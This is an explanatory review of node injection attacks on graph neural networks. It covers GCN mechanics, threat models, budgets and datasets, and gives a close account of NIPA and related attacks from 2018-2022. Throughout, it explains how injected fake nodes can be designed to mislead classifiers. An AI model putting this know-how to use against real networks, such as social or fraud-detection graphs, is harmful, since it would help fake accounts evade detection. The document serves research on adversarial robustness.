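# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks, 2019 to 2022

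## Graph neural networks and the effect of adding a node

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies each node of a network from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and connections, without changing the existing nodes or connections. If the attack works, the model misclassifies some of the existing nodes. The new nodes could be new accounts on a social network or fake papers in a citation database.

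Researchers developed the best-known node injection attacks between 2019 and 2022. Some used reinforcement learning to place the new nodes. Others used a simplified version of the model to calculate the most damaging features, or added only a single node. Researchers later looked for the existing nodes that are easiest to influence, and then for ways to make the new nodes resemble their neighbours. All of these attacks exploit the way the models average features over neighbours.

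### How a graph convolutional network classifies a node

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the graphs these attacks target, each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The standard small example is Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers in which an edge is a citation. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), each paper belongs to one of seven subfields of AI and has 1,433 binary features, each showing whether a particular word from a fixed list occurs in the paper. Node classification means predicting the class of every node when only some are labelled. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 in total for Cora.

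Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the one that most injection attacks build on. It takes two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node. Adding the identity matrix gives every node an edge to itself, so that it keeps some of its own features: Ã = A + I. The degree of a node is its number of edges, and D̃ is the diagonal matrix of degrees with the self-edge counted in. The model then rescales Ã:

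Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2)

For two connected nodes i and j with degrees dᵢ and dⱼ, the entry of Â is 1/√((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)). Without this normalisation, a node with a hundred neighbours would end up with far larger numbers than a node with two. The two-layer GCN is

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

The product ÂX replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. The learned matrix W₀ combines these features into a shorter list of hidden values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A second multiplication by Â sums over neighbours again, W₁ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. After these two rounds of summing, a node's prediction depends on every node up to two edges away.

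Neighbours contribute a great deal to a GCN's accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compared a two-layer GCN, which reached 79.8% accuracy, with a two-layer network that ignored the edges, which reached 55.9%.

The ReLU step matters much less. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) left it out in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*. Without it, the two weight matrices merge into one, W, and the model becomes softmax(Â²XW). In their experiments, this linearised GCN scored 81.0% on Cora, against 81.4% for the full GCN. On two other citation graphs, it scored 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer and was level with the full GCN on Pubmed.

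Attackers had already found a use for this simplification. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, trained a linearised GCN as a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim while the attacker works out what to change. They also dropped the softmax, since it does not affect which class has the highest score. What remains, Â²XW, is linear in every feature. Suppose the attacker wants the target node v to leave its class c₀ for class c. Raising feature i of some node u by one changes the gap between the two scores by exactly

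Â²(v,u) × (W(i,c) − W(i,c₀))

The first factor measures how strongly u influences v through the graph, and the second measures how much the feature raises the score of c relative to c₀. Finding the best feature requires no search or repeated training.

### Transductive and inductive learning

An attacker's situation depends on how the GNN is trained. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) describe node classification on a single graph as transductive learning, in which the test nodes, with their features and edges, are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. The usual experiments on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed work this way. An attacker who changes the test nodes therefore also changes the training data. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attack in this setting should still work after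 the model is retrained on the altered graph.

In inductive learning, a model must handle nodes that were not in its training data. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced GraphSAGE, which learns a rule for combining a node's features with those of its neighbours and then applies it to new nodes. They trained it on the first 20 days of a month of Reddit posts and tested it on the remaining days. In this setting, an attacker can add nodes after training, while the model's weights stay fixed.

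A poisoning attack happens before training, and an evasion attack targets a fixed model. A GCN is vulnerable to both. The sizes of W₀ and W₁ depend on the number of features and classes, not the number of nodes, so a trained GCN can process a larger graph.

### What an injected node changes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, write node injection as an enlargement of the two matrices. With semicolons separating the rows of blocks:

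A′ = ( A, E ; Eᵀ, O )  and  X′ = ( X ; X_in )

E records the edges between existing and injected nodes, O the edges among the injected nodes, and X_in the injected nodes' features. The attacker chooses them but cannot change A or X. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) adds a budget of at most b injected nodes, with at most d edges on each and a limit on the size of their features.

Modification attacks, which came first, edit A and X directly. Nettack (Zügner et al.) repeatedly makes the single edge or feature change that does most to push a chosen node out of its class, as measured on the linearised GCN. Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann) treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, differentiates the attacker's loss through the whole training run, and flips the edges that most reduce accuracy across the graph. Gradient-sign attacks, adapted from image recognition, use the gradient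 of a trained model's loss with respect to edges and features to choose the flips expected to increase that loss most.

These attacks are strong when the attacker can edit the graph. In the 2018 experiments, a GCN correctly classified 90% of the chosen Cora nodes before the attack, 1% after Nettack and retraining, and 3% after the gradient-sign attack. Nettack remains a common benchmark, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes it among the attacks for testing GNNs.

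Injection leaves A and X intact but changes Â. Each new edge to an existing node raises that node's degree, so the normalisation gives its old neighbours less weight. An injected node therefore adds its own features and also dilutes those of the original neighbours.

### A worked example

In a simple example, each node has a single score, positive for class A and negative for class B, and the model replaces each node's score with the mean of its own score and its neighbours' scores. One variant of GraphSAGE uses this averaging rule with learned weights added.

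The target and its only neighbour each have a score of +1. Their mean is 1, so the model predicts A. If an attacker connects a new node with a score of −4 to the target, the mean becomes (1 + 1 − 4)/3 = −0.67, and the prediction changes to B.

Suppose next that the system clips scores at −1. One injected node gives (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, which is still A. Two give exactly 0, and three give (1 + 1 − 3)/5 = −0.2, which flips the target. An attacker limited to two nodes therefore fails, although one node was enough without clipping.

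The target's degree counts in the same way. If the target has k neighbours, all at +1, and the attacker can go down to −c, the flip takes more than (k+1)/c injected nodes:

| Honest neighbours of the target | Injected nodes needed at −4 | Injected nodes needed at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 |
| 99 | 26 | 101 |

Real attacks face limits of this sort. Zou and colleagues restrict injected features because a defender could otherwise filter out nodes with abnormal values. The KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, had a track on attacking GNNs. Features in its citation graph range from −1.74 to 1.63, and those of injected nodes must stay between −1 and 1. On Cora, where features are zeros and ones, the limits concern how many words a fake paper may contain and in which combinations.

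The GCN's own normalisation gives different results because it also depends on the degree of the injected node. For the first target, suppose its neighbour has no other edges. If the injected node has only one edge, its weight is 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.41, and a score of −4 brings the target to −0.89. If it has a hundred edges, its weight falls to 0.06 and the target stays at +0.51. An attacker using one node against many targets therefore loses nothing by adding edges under plain averaging, but under the GCN's rule every extra edge weakens the others. Clipping also protects the target less under the GCN's rule, since two single-edge nodes at −1 are enough, where plain averaging needed three.

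The same calculation works for the two-layer linearised GCN. If an injected node j attaches directly to the target v and the two share no neighbours, its influence is

Â²(v,j) = 1/√(d̃ᵥ d̃ⱼ) × (1/d̃ᵥ + 1/d̃ⱼ)

where d̃ is the degree after the attack plus one. For a single-edge injected node this comes to 0.34 if the target started with one neighbour, and to 0.08 if it started with twenty.

### The fake-node attack of 2018

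The idea of attacking a GCN by adding nodes goes back to October 2018, when Wang, Cheng and colleagues released "Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes", later retitled *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*. They argued that adding nodes is more practical than changing an existing user's connections, because an attacker has to get into that user's account to change them, while anyone can register new accounts.

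Their basic method, Greedy, starts with fake nodes that have no features or edges. At each step it computes the gradient of an attack objective and adds the one edge and the one feature with the largest gradients, until it reaches the limit on added edges and features. The objective sums, over the target nodes, the gap between the highest class score and the score of the correct class. As printed, this formula gives a gap and a gradient of zero for any node that the model still classifies correctly, so the method has no gradient to follow for that node. The working version presumably compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, as Nettack does.

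The second method, Greedy-GAN, adds a discriminator, a small neural network that learns to tell fake nodes from real ones. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other. The attack alternates between making 100 greedy changes and training the discriminator for 10 rounds, and its objective now rewards features that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator uses only features, so it would not detect an odd pattern of edges.

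On Cora, the team picked 100 target nodes at random and added fake nodes amounting to 2.5% of the graph, with ten edges each on average. Before the attack, the GCN classified 81% of the targets correctly. Fake nodes with random features and edges lowered accuracy only to 79%, while Greedy lowered it to 3% and Greedy-GAN to 9%. A separate classifier detected the Greedy-GAN nodes less reliably, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.47 against 0.67 for Greedy.

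The attack behind these figures could add about 68 fake nodes and 680 edges. That is enough for almost seven edges per target, while the average paper in Cora has four. The worked example suggests that an attack on that scale should succeed.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues also grouped their targets by degree in one run on Citeseer. Greedy cut accuracy from 78% to 4% among nodes with up to five edges, from 83% to 25% among those with six to ten, and from 100% to 50% among those with eleven to twenty. Above twenty edges, accuracy stayed at 100%. This trend is consistent with averaging over neighbors, but the upper groups are tiny. The percentages fit group sizes of 81, 12, 6 and 1, so the last figure probably describes a single node. Zügner and colleagues found a much flatter pattern for Nettack, which left 0.3% of the nodes with one to five edges correctly classified and 5% of those with more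 than a hundred. However, Nettack's budget was the target's degree plus two changes, whereas a high degree protects a node when the attacker's budget is fixed.

The team's test on Reddit suggests that fake nodes might do more damage when their feature values are unrestricted. Against a GraphSAGE model, changing existing edges lowered accuracy on single targets from 98% to 95%, while adding fake nodes lowered it to 7%. The team attributes the larger drop to Reddit's continuous features, which make it easier for a fake node to pass new information to its neighbour than Cora's binary features do.

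In 2018, Wang, Cheng and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to study fake nodes as an attack on GCNs. Later papers often overlooked their work. Wang, Luo and colleagues listed "A New Attack Scenario" among their contributions in 2020, and the only earlier injection work they named was NIPA, a reinforcement-learning attack that Sun and colleagues published in 2019. They also left the 2018 paper's Greedy attack out of their comparisons, although they included an adapted gradient-sign attack that works in much the same way. Zou and colleagues credited the scenario to NIPA and to Wang, Luo and colleagues. A paper from 2019 or later that claims to have introduced node injection against GNNs is therefore wrong, though it may be the first to use a particular method, such as reinforcement learning or a closed-form solution for the features. The 2018 paper had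 a distant forerunner in 2017, when Chen and colleagues added hand-designed noise to a graph of internet domain look-ups to mislead a clustering algorithm rather than a neural network.

### The datasets

The same few graphs recur throughout this literature. Below, the sizes of the first three come from Kipf and Welling, and those of Reddit, ogbn-arxiv and the KDD Cup graph come from Zou and colleagues.

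| Dataset | What it contains | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | AI papers and their citations | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | Scientific papers and their citations | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
| Pubmed | Medical papers and their citations | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |
| Reddit | Posts, joined if the same user commented on both | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 41 | 602 |
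| ogbn-arxiv | Computer science papers and their citations | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 40 | 128 |
| ogbn-products | Amazon products that customers bought together | about 2.4 million | about 62 million | 47 | 100 |
| KDD Cup 2020 | Papers and their citations, from the competition | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 18 | 100 |

Papers that name the same dataset may use different graphs or train on different shares of the nodes. Wang, Luo and colleagues keep only the largest connected part of each citation network, which reduces Cora to 2,485 nodes and Citeseer to 2,110, and they use a sample of about 149,000 Reddit posts. Kipf and Welling trained on 5% of Cora's nodes, while both Wang teams trained on 10%. Accuracies on Cora from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

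Whether an attack budget is large also depends on the size of the graph. On the KDD Cup graph, the attacker may add 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each, or up to 50,000 edges for 50,000 test nodes. That is an average of one injected edge per target, compared with about seven available to the 2018 attack on Cora.

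## What an attacker is assumed to know, control and want

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, what they can see and what counts as success. Papers on node injection differ on when the attacker adds nodes, which existing nodes they want to damage, what they know about the model, how much they may add and which parts of an injected node they choose. Researchers also use the same terms for different assumptions, so two attacks with the same label may involve quite different problems.

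### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning and evasion differ in whether the injected nodes arrive before or after the victim model trains.

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces NIPA, a poisoning attack. The attacker adds fake nodes with fake labels, and the model learns from those labels along with the real ones. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduces G-NIA, an evasion attack in which the attacker adds one node to the graph after training.

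Write G for the clean graph, G′ for the graph with injected nodes, and θ for the model's weights. In both cases the attacker looks for the G′ that causes the most errors when a model with weights θ* classifies it. The weights come from different training problems:

Poisoning: θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(G′))

Evasion: θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(G))

Under poisoning, the trained weights θ* depend on which nodes the attacker injects, so the attacker has to train a model to evaluate each set of nodes. This makes poisoning a bilevel optimisation problem, with a training problem inside the attack problem. Under evasion, the attack doesn't affect θ*, so comparing a thousand candidate attacks takes one training run and a thousand predictions, rather than the thousand training runs needed under poisoning.

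Poisoning attackers usually don't fully compute how retraining on the altered graph will change the victim model. NIPA scores its choices with a stand-in classifier that the attacker trains. AFGSM, which Wang, Luo and colleagues built on the linearised GCN, uses weights from the clean graph in its basic form and ignores the retraining that follows the attack.

AFGSM is also hard to classify under the definitions because its injected nodes have no labels. Wang, Luo and colleagues reason that attackers can rarely change the training data, so they add the new nodes to the unlabelled test nodes. AFGSM is still a poisoning attack because they then retrain the model on the altered graph.

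An unlabelled node can affect training because a GCN predicts a labelled node's class from that node's neighbourhood. In a two-layer GCN, an injected node's features enter the training loss if it attaches to a labelled node or to a neighbour of one. If it attaches one step further out, its features do not reach the labelled node, but it slightly changes the normalisation by raising the degree of a node whose features do. If it attaches any further away, the loss does not change, so poisoning with unlabelled nodes has the same effect as evasion.

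Sun and colleagues write that the injected nodes in their NIPA experiments appear only in the training phase. Taken literally, this means the model makes its predictions on the clean graph and all the damage comes through the trained weights. Their formal objective, however, counts errors on the poisoned graph.

| Attack | Injected nodes present in training | Injected nodes have training labels | Injected nodes present at prediction |
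|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Yes | Yes | Yes in the objective, apparently no in the experiments |
| AFGSM | Yes | No | Yes |
| G-NIA | No | No | Yes |

Later papers describe these differences inconsistently. Tao and colleagues write that earlier injection attacks generally assume a model trained on labelled malicious nodes, which is true of NIPA but not of AFGSM. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists AFGSM as an evasion attack, which fits how it calculates its changes but not how Wang, Luo and colleagues tested it. Zou and colleagues list AFGSM as a poisoning attack.

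The difference between poisoning and evasion matters when researchers adapt an attack from one to the other. One of the two things NIPA optimises is the injected node's label, which has no effect on a model that has finished training. When Tao and colleagues adapted NIPA to evasion, they used the label only to choose which class's average features the injected node should imitate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, argue that researchers should test evasion for now, because the defender can then compare incoming data with a clean training graph. Under poisoning, the defender never sees the clean graph and cannot tell how far someone has altered it. High training accuracy doesn't show that the graph is clean, since a GCN still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes when Chen and colleagues gave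 every node in Cora a random label.

They add that evasion requires inductive learning, because the training graph and the test graph differ. This requirement is stricter than common practice. In Tao and colleagues' evasion objective, the victim model trains on the whole original graph, including the target nodes, and only the injected node is absent from training.

### One node, a group or the whole graph

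An untargeted attacker wants to lower accuracy over the whole graph. NIPA's objective, for example, counts errors over all unlabelled nodes. A targeted attacker wants particular nodes misclassified, and AFGSM attacks one such node at a time. Tao and colleagues also test groups of three targets that lie within two edges of each other, where a single injected node has to make the model misclassify all three.

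The main practical difference is that an untargeted attacker can concentrate the budget on nodes with few neighbours, whose predictions are the easiest to change. TDGIA does this on the KDD Cup graph, where all 50,000 test nodes are formally targets. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for one specific well-connected node does not have this option.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues used "targeted" and "non-targeted" differently in 2018. In their usage, a targeted attack forces the model to give a node a label the attacker has picked, and a non-targeted attack only has to make the prediction wrong. This is closer to the usage in research on image classifiers. Their attack on 100 chosen Cora nodes was therefore non-targeted in their terms, though most later papers would call it targeted.

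Papers also differ on what counts as a wrong prediction. Tao and colleagues compare the prediction with the node's true label. GA2C, the reinforcement-learning attack of Ju and colleagues, has no access to true labels, so it rewards any change from the model's original prediction. Such a change can correct a prediction that was already wrong, and the GCN in their experiments misclassifies 18.5% of Cora's test nodes before the attack. NIPA's attacker may use true labels where they are available and otherwise relies on the predictions of a model trained on the clean graph.

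### Three meanings of "black-box"

A white-box attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, and papers differ in what else they assume it has.

In Tao and colleagues' black-box test, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's type, parameters or outputs. The attacker develops the attack on a surrogate GCN and then uses it against GAT and APPNP, two GNNs of different design, so its success depends entirely on whether it transfers to them.

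Zou and colleagues follow the KDD Cup 2020 rules. The attacker can see the whole graph and the labels of the training and validation nodes, but not the labels of the target nodes or the model's architecture, parameters or defence mechanism.

Ju and colleagues give their attacker the adjacency and feature matrices but no labels, and let it query the victim model. Their attack, GA2C, adds an edge, reads the victim's class probabilities for the target node and uses the increase in loss as its reward. On Cora, with three injected nodes and about four edges on each, a single attempt can take twelve queries.

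The attackers assumed by Tao and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues are similar. Both hold the graph and the training labels and rely on transfer. Tao and colleagues list only what the attacker lacks, but a surrogate GCN has to learn from labelled nodes, and G-NIA trains on the same labelled nodes as the victim model. GA2C's attacker needs no labels but has to query the victim model while altering the graph, so neither assumption is strictly weaker than the other.

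Papers define "black-box" differently, which explains some conflicting claims of priority. Ju and colleagues describe their 2022 paper as the first formal study of node injection in the black-box setting. By then the KDD Cup had run a black-box injection contest, and Zou and colleagues had published black-box results, as had Tao and colleagues. Ju and colleagues' claim can hold only if "black-box" means that the attacker has no labels but can query the victim model.

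Ju and colleagues call AFGSM and G-NIA white-box attacks and NIPA a grey-box one, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. A list of what each attack needs gives a different picture:

| Attack | Needs training labels | Needs the victim's weights or answers | Label given by Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Yes | No | Grey-box |
| AFGSM | Yes | No | White-box |
| G-NIA, main experiments | Yes | Weights | White-box |
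| G-NIA, transfer test | Yes | No | White-box |
| GA2C | No | Answers | Black-box |

AFGSM computes its changes on a surrogate model that the attacker trains. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested these changes on GAT and on DeepWalk, which learns a representation of each node without labels. Those two tests come close to a black-box attack by the KDD Cup's definition, although nobody used the term for them. For their own comparison, Ju and colleagues gave AFGSM and G-NIA a surrogate model, which is the procedure the other two teams call a black-box attack.

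### Which parts of the injected node the attacker sets

An injected node has edges, features and, under poisoning, possibly a label. NIPA's attacker chooses the label and the edges, but the node's features are the average of all existing nodes' features plus random noise. Sun and colleagues left better features to future work. The attackers in AFGSM, G-NIA, TDGIA and GA2C choose edges and features.

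Wang, Luo and colleagues also tried two weaker attackers. The first cannot design features, perhaps because they do not know how the system turns raw data into numbers. The injected nodes instead copy features from randomly chosen existing nodes, and the attacker optimises only the edges. The attack still worked but did much less damage. Zügner and colleagues had found features fairly unimportant when they attacked existing nodes with Nettack. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an attacker can change an existing node's features only slightly but can set an injected node's features from scratch.

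In the other variant, the attacker cannot connect to the target directly. For instance, some Facebook users accept friend requests only from people they share a friend with. The injected node must then attach to a node near the target, which makes the attack considerably weaker.

The linearised GCN gives a rough estimate of how much influence an injected node loses by attaching to a neighbour of the target instead of the target itself. Suppose the target has one neighbour, which has no other edges, and the injected node has a single edge. The injected node's influence is 0.34 if it attaches directly to the target, as in the earlier example, and half that, 1/(√2 × 3 × √2) = 0.17, if it attaches to the neighbour.

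### How budgets are counted

Sun and colleagues express NIPA's budget as a share of the graph. They add between 1% and 10% as many nodes as the graph already has, with as many edges per new node as an average existing node, and avoid higher shares because a defender would notice them. Other papers set a budget for each target, and the KDD Cup sets one for all targets together. Counting edges per target puts them on a common scale:

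| Attack and graph | Injected nodes | Edges allowed | Target nodes | Edges per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA on Citeseer, smallest budget | 21 | 75 | 1,688 | 0.04 |
| NIPA on Citeseer, largest budget | 211 | 751 | 1,688 | 0.4 |
| TDGIA on the KDD Cup graph | 500 | 44,000 | 50,000 | 0.9 |
| G-NIA, single target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GA2C on Cora, largest budget | 3 | about 12 | 1 | about 12 |
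| AFGSM on Cora and Citeseer | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Zou and colleagues limited each node TDGIA injects to 88 edges, fewer than the competition's rules allow, because many of the competing defences delete nodes with close to 100 edges.

A budget of one node with one edge is the smallest in the table for a single target, but Tao and colleagues attack each target separately, starting from the clean graph every time. To attack all 2,110 nodes of their Citeseer graph at once, an attacker would have to add 2,110 nodes, doubling the graph's size. NIPA's largest budget is a tenth of that, but its attacker does not have to succeed against any particular node.

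Small changes in the feature budget also affect the attack's success rate. OPTI, the slower companion method to G-NIA, optimises an injected node from scratch for each target. On Citeseer, it made the GCN misclassify 94.98% of targets when the injected node could have as many words as the wordiest existing paper, and 86.97% when the node was limited to the average number of words. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to this limit.

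### Why the reported results cannot be compared directly

Four of the papers report results for a GCN on Citeseer. The table gives them all as accuracy, with Tao and colleagues' misclassification rates subtracted from 100%.

| Attack | Nodes scored | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA, 211 nodes in total | All unlabelled nodes (80% of the graph) | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| AFGSM, 10 nodes per target | 50 chosen targets | 89.2% | 22.4% |
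| G-NIA, 1 node per target | A random fifth of the graph | 78.0% | 14.5% |
| GA2C, 3 nodes per target | 1,000 test nodes | 70.3% | 51.8% |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the attacks, since the accuracies differ even before the attack. They differ partly because the teams trained on different amounts of data. Sun et al. and Wang, Luo et al. trained on a tenth of the nodes, Tao et al. on almost two thirds, and Ju et al. on 20 nodes per class.

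Reported results also depend on which nodes are counted. Wang, Luo and colleagues chose 50 targets that a surrogate model had classified correctly: the ten it was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about and thirty at random. With 50 targets, each one changes the reported rate by two percentage points. The misclassification rate of Tao and colleagues also includes the 22% of nodes that the model got wrong without any attack. GA2C's figure differs from an ordinary test accuracy because each of the 1,000 test nodes had its own allowance of up to three injected nodes.

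Three of these papers test AFGSM against a GCN on Citeseer, with different results. In its original test, it left 22.4% of the targets correctly classified. Tao and colleagues gave it only one node and one edge against a model with fixed weights, and it left 15.4%. Ju and colleagues gave it a surrogate model and one node with several edges, and it left 65.2%, or 54.8% with three nodes. Ju and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to the black-box setting. That may be right, but the amount of training data and the number of edges also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

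The KDD Cup measure is further still from simple accuracy. The organisers ran each attack against many defended models and sorted the resulting accuracies from highest to lowest, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ. The score is

s_weighted = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase along the list. The models that withstand the attack best therefore count most. According to Zou and colleagues, most of the top attacks cut an undefended GCN from 68.37% to less than 35%, but they could hardly lower the weighted average over twelve strong defences, which started at 68.57%, by more than four points.

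Weighting can also reverse a ranking. The competition entry "simong" lowered the plain average of the twelve defences to 60.02%, compared with 61.18% for "u1234". On the weighted score "u1234" did better, with 64.87% against 66.29% for "simong".

Chen and colleagues report the highest accuracy among a group of defences, so an attack scores well only if it hurts every model in the group. Their simplest attack connects injected nodes at random and optimises their features. On Cora, it lowered the average accuracy over all their defence models from 84.74% to 61.09%, but lowered the maximum over their most robust group only from 87.29% to 85.74%.

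Wang, Cheng and colleagues report a 78% success rate for their targeted attack on a group of 100 nodes. They count only nodes that receive the label the attacker picked, so a node that ends up in another wrong class counts as a failure, though it would lower accuracy just the same.

Chen and colleagues also report that a plain neural network, which ignores edges, reaches 61.75% accuracy on Cora. Injected nodes cannot affect its predictions once it has finished training. If an attack pushes a GNN below that figure, the defender would get higher accuracy by ignoring the graph.

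## Attacks that learn by trial and error: reinforcement learning

An attacker can add or omit each possible edge of an injected node, and the damage from one edge depends on the others. Even on a small graph, there are far too many combinations to try them all. A reinforcement-learning attacker tries some, checks how they affect a classifier, and learns which kinds of choices tend to cause errors. Dai and colleagues did this in 2018 by changing edges between existing nodes, and NIPA applied the approach to injected nodes in 2019.

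### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (the program that makes the choices) takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In an injection attack, the state is the current graph, an action adds an edge, and the reward reflects the harm done to the classifier.

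Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q*(s, a) = r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Sun and colleagues set it to 0.9. Suppose one edge earns −1 now but leads to a state where the best action is worth 3. Its value is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. Another edge earns +1 and leads to a state where the best action is worth 0.5, so its value is 1.45. The agent takes the first edge even though its immediate reward is lower. Real problems have too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates Q instead.

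### How NIPA builds its attack

Sun and colleagues released NIPA in 2019 and published it at the Web Conference in 2020 as *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections*. The attack starts with injected nodes that have random labels and no edges, then adds one edge per step.

The state is the current graph together with the injected nodes' labels. A small neural network turns every node into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the whole graph. A second network encodes the labels. One new edge barely changes an average over thousands of nodes, so the agent probably receives almost the same state from one step to the next.

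At each step, the agent makes three linked choices. It picks an injected node, connects it to any other node, original or injected, and then picks a label for the injected node, which can replace the one it had.

If the agent made these choices together, it would have to compare every combination. On Cora-ML, a citation graph of machine-learning papers with 2,810 nodes in its largest connected part and seven classes, adding 1% more nodes means adding 28. The agent would then face 28 × 2,838 × 7 = 556,248 joint actions. Choosing in sequence takes only 28 + 2,838 + 7 = 2,873 scores. The saving grows with the attack:

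| Cora-ML | 1% added | 10% added |
|---|---|---|
| Injected nodes | 28 | 281 |
| Nodes to choose from for the other end | 2,838 | 3,091 |
| Labels | 7 | 7 |
| Joint actions | 556,248 | 6,079,997 |
| Scores needed in sequence | 2,873 | 3,379 |

However, the agent chooses an injected node before it scores any pair, so it can miss a very damaging edge if that edge's injected node doesn't look promising by itself.

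Three Q-networks, each with two layers, do the scoring:

Q₁(state, injected node)

Q₂(state, injected node, other node)

Q₃(state, injected node, label)

At each stage the agent takes the highest-scoring option, but during training it sometimes picks at random to explore. It stores its past steps and trains on random samples of them, as is standard in Q-learning with neural networks.

After each step, the attacker counts the errors its stand-in classifier makes on a set of validation nodes. The reward is +1 if the errors have gone up and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues reward every step because an attack runs for many steps and the agent needs feedback along the way. They use +1 and −1 because accuracy changes so little from one edge to the next that using it directly made training unstable.

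The rule loses information. An edge that changes no prediction earns −1, the same as an edge that helps the victim. The Cora-ML validation set has only about 281 nodes, so many edges must change no prediction. The reward also doesn't depend on how much damage an edge does. Two edges that each cause one new error earn +2 in total, while an edge that causes ten new errors and a second that causes none earn a total of 0.

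The attack stops when the edge budget runs out. On Cora-ML, this happens after about 160 edges for 28 injected nodes and about 1,600 for 281. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12% of its value and one 50 steps away for 0.5%, so the agent plans over a small part of the attack at a time.

### What NIPA achieved

Sun and colleagues tested NIPA against a GCN on Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed. They used four attack sizes, from 1% to 10% added nodes, and averaged the results over five random splits of the original nodes.

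They compared it with simpler ways of placing the same number of edges. The random baseline joins the injected nodes to each other at about the density of the original graph, then attaches them to original nodes at random. A second baseline favours well-connected nodes. The fast gradient attack begins with the edges from that second baseline and then adds or removes edges according to the gradient of a GCN's loss. A version of NIPA with random labels shows how much the choice of label contributes. These are the GCN's accuracies with 10% added nodes:

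| Graph | Before the attack | Random edges | Fast gradient attack | NIPA, random labels | NIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.3% | 71.5% | 66.9% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 72.1% | 69.8% |
| Pubmed | 85.6% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 70.4% | 69.0% |

NIPA does the most damage on all three graphs, but random edges, which need no learning, account for 38% of the accuracy drop it causes on Citeseer, 52% on Pubmed and 63% on Cora-ML. Choosing the labels adds only one to two points at this budget, which is less than the spread between the five runs. The effect is probably still real, because NIPA with chosen labels did better at every budget on every graph.

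Learned edges matter more when the budget is small. On Citeseer, injecting 21 nodes with 75 learned edges lowered accuracy to 70.1%, while random edges left it at 75.8%. The learned attack caused about 120 extra errors among the 1,688 test nodes, which is more than one per added edge.

In two further experiments, the attack grew stronger when each injected node had more edges, from three up to ten, and when edges were deleted from the original graph beforehand. Both results are expected given the averaging in a GCN.

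As evidence that the attack is hard to notice, Sun and colleagues compared five statistics of the graph before and after. These figures are for 10% added nodes:

| Statistic | Citeseer before | Citeseer after | Pubmed before | Pubmed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of degrees (Gini coefficient) | 0.427 | 0.487 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Average path length | 9.31 | 7.37 | 6.34 | 6.24 |
| Evenness of degrees (entropy) | 0.954 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
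| Power-law exponent of degrees | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| Triangles | 1,083 | 1,214 | 12,520 | 14,912 |

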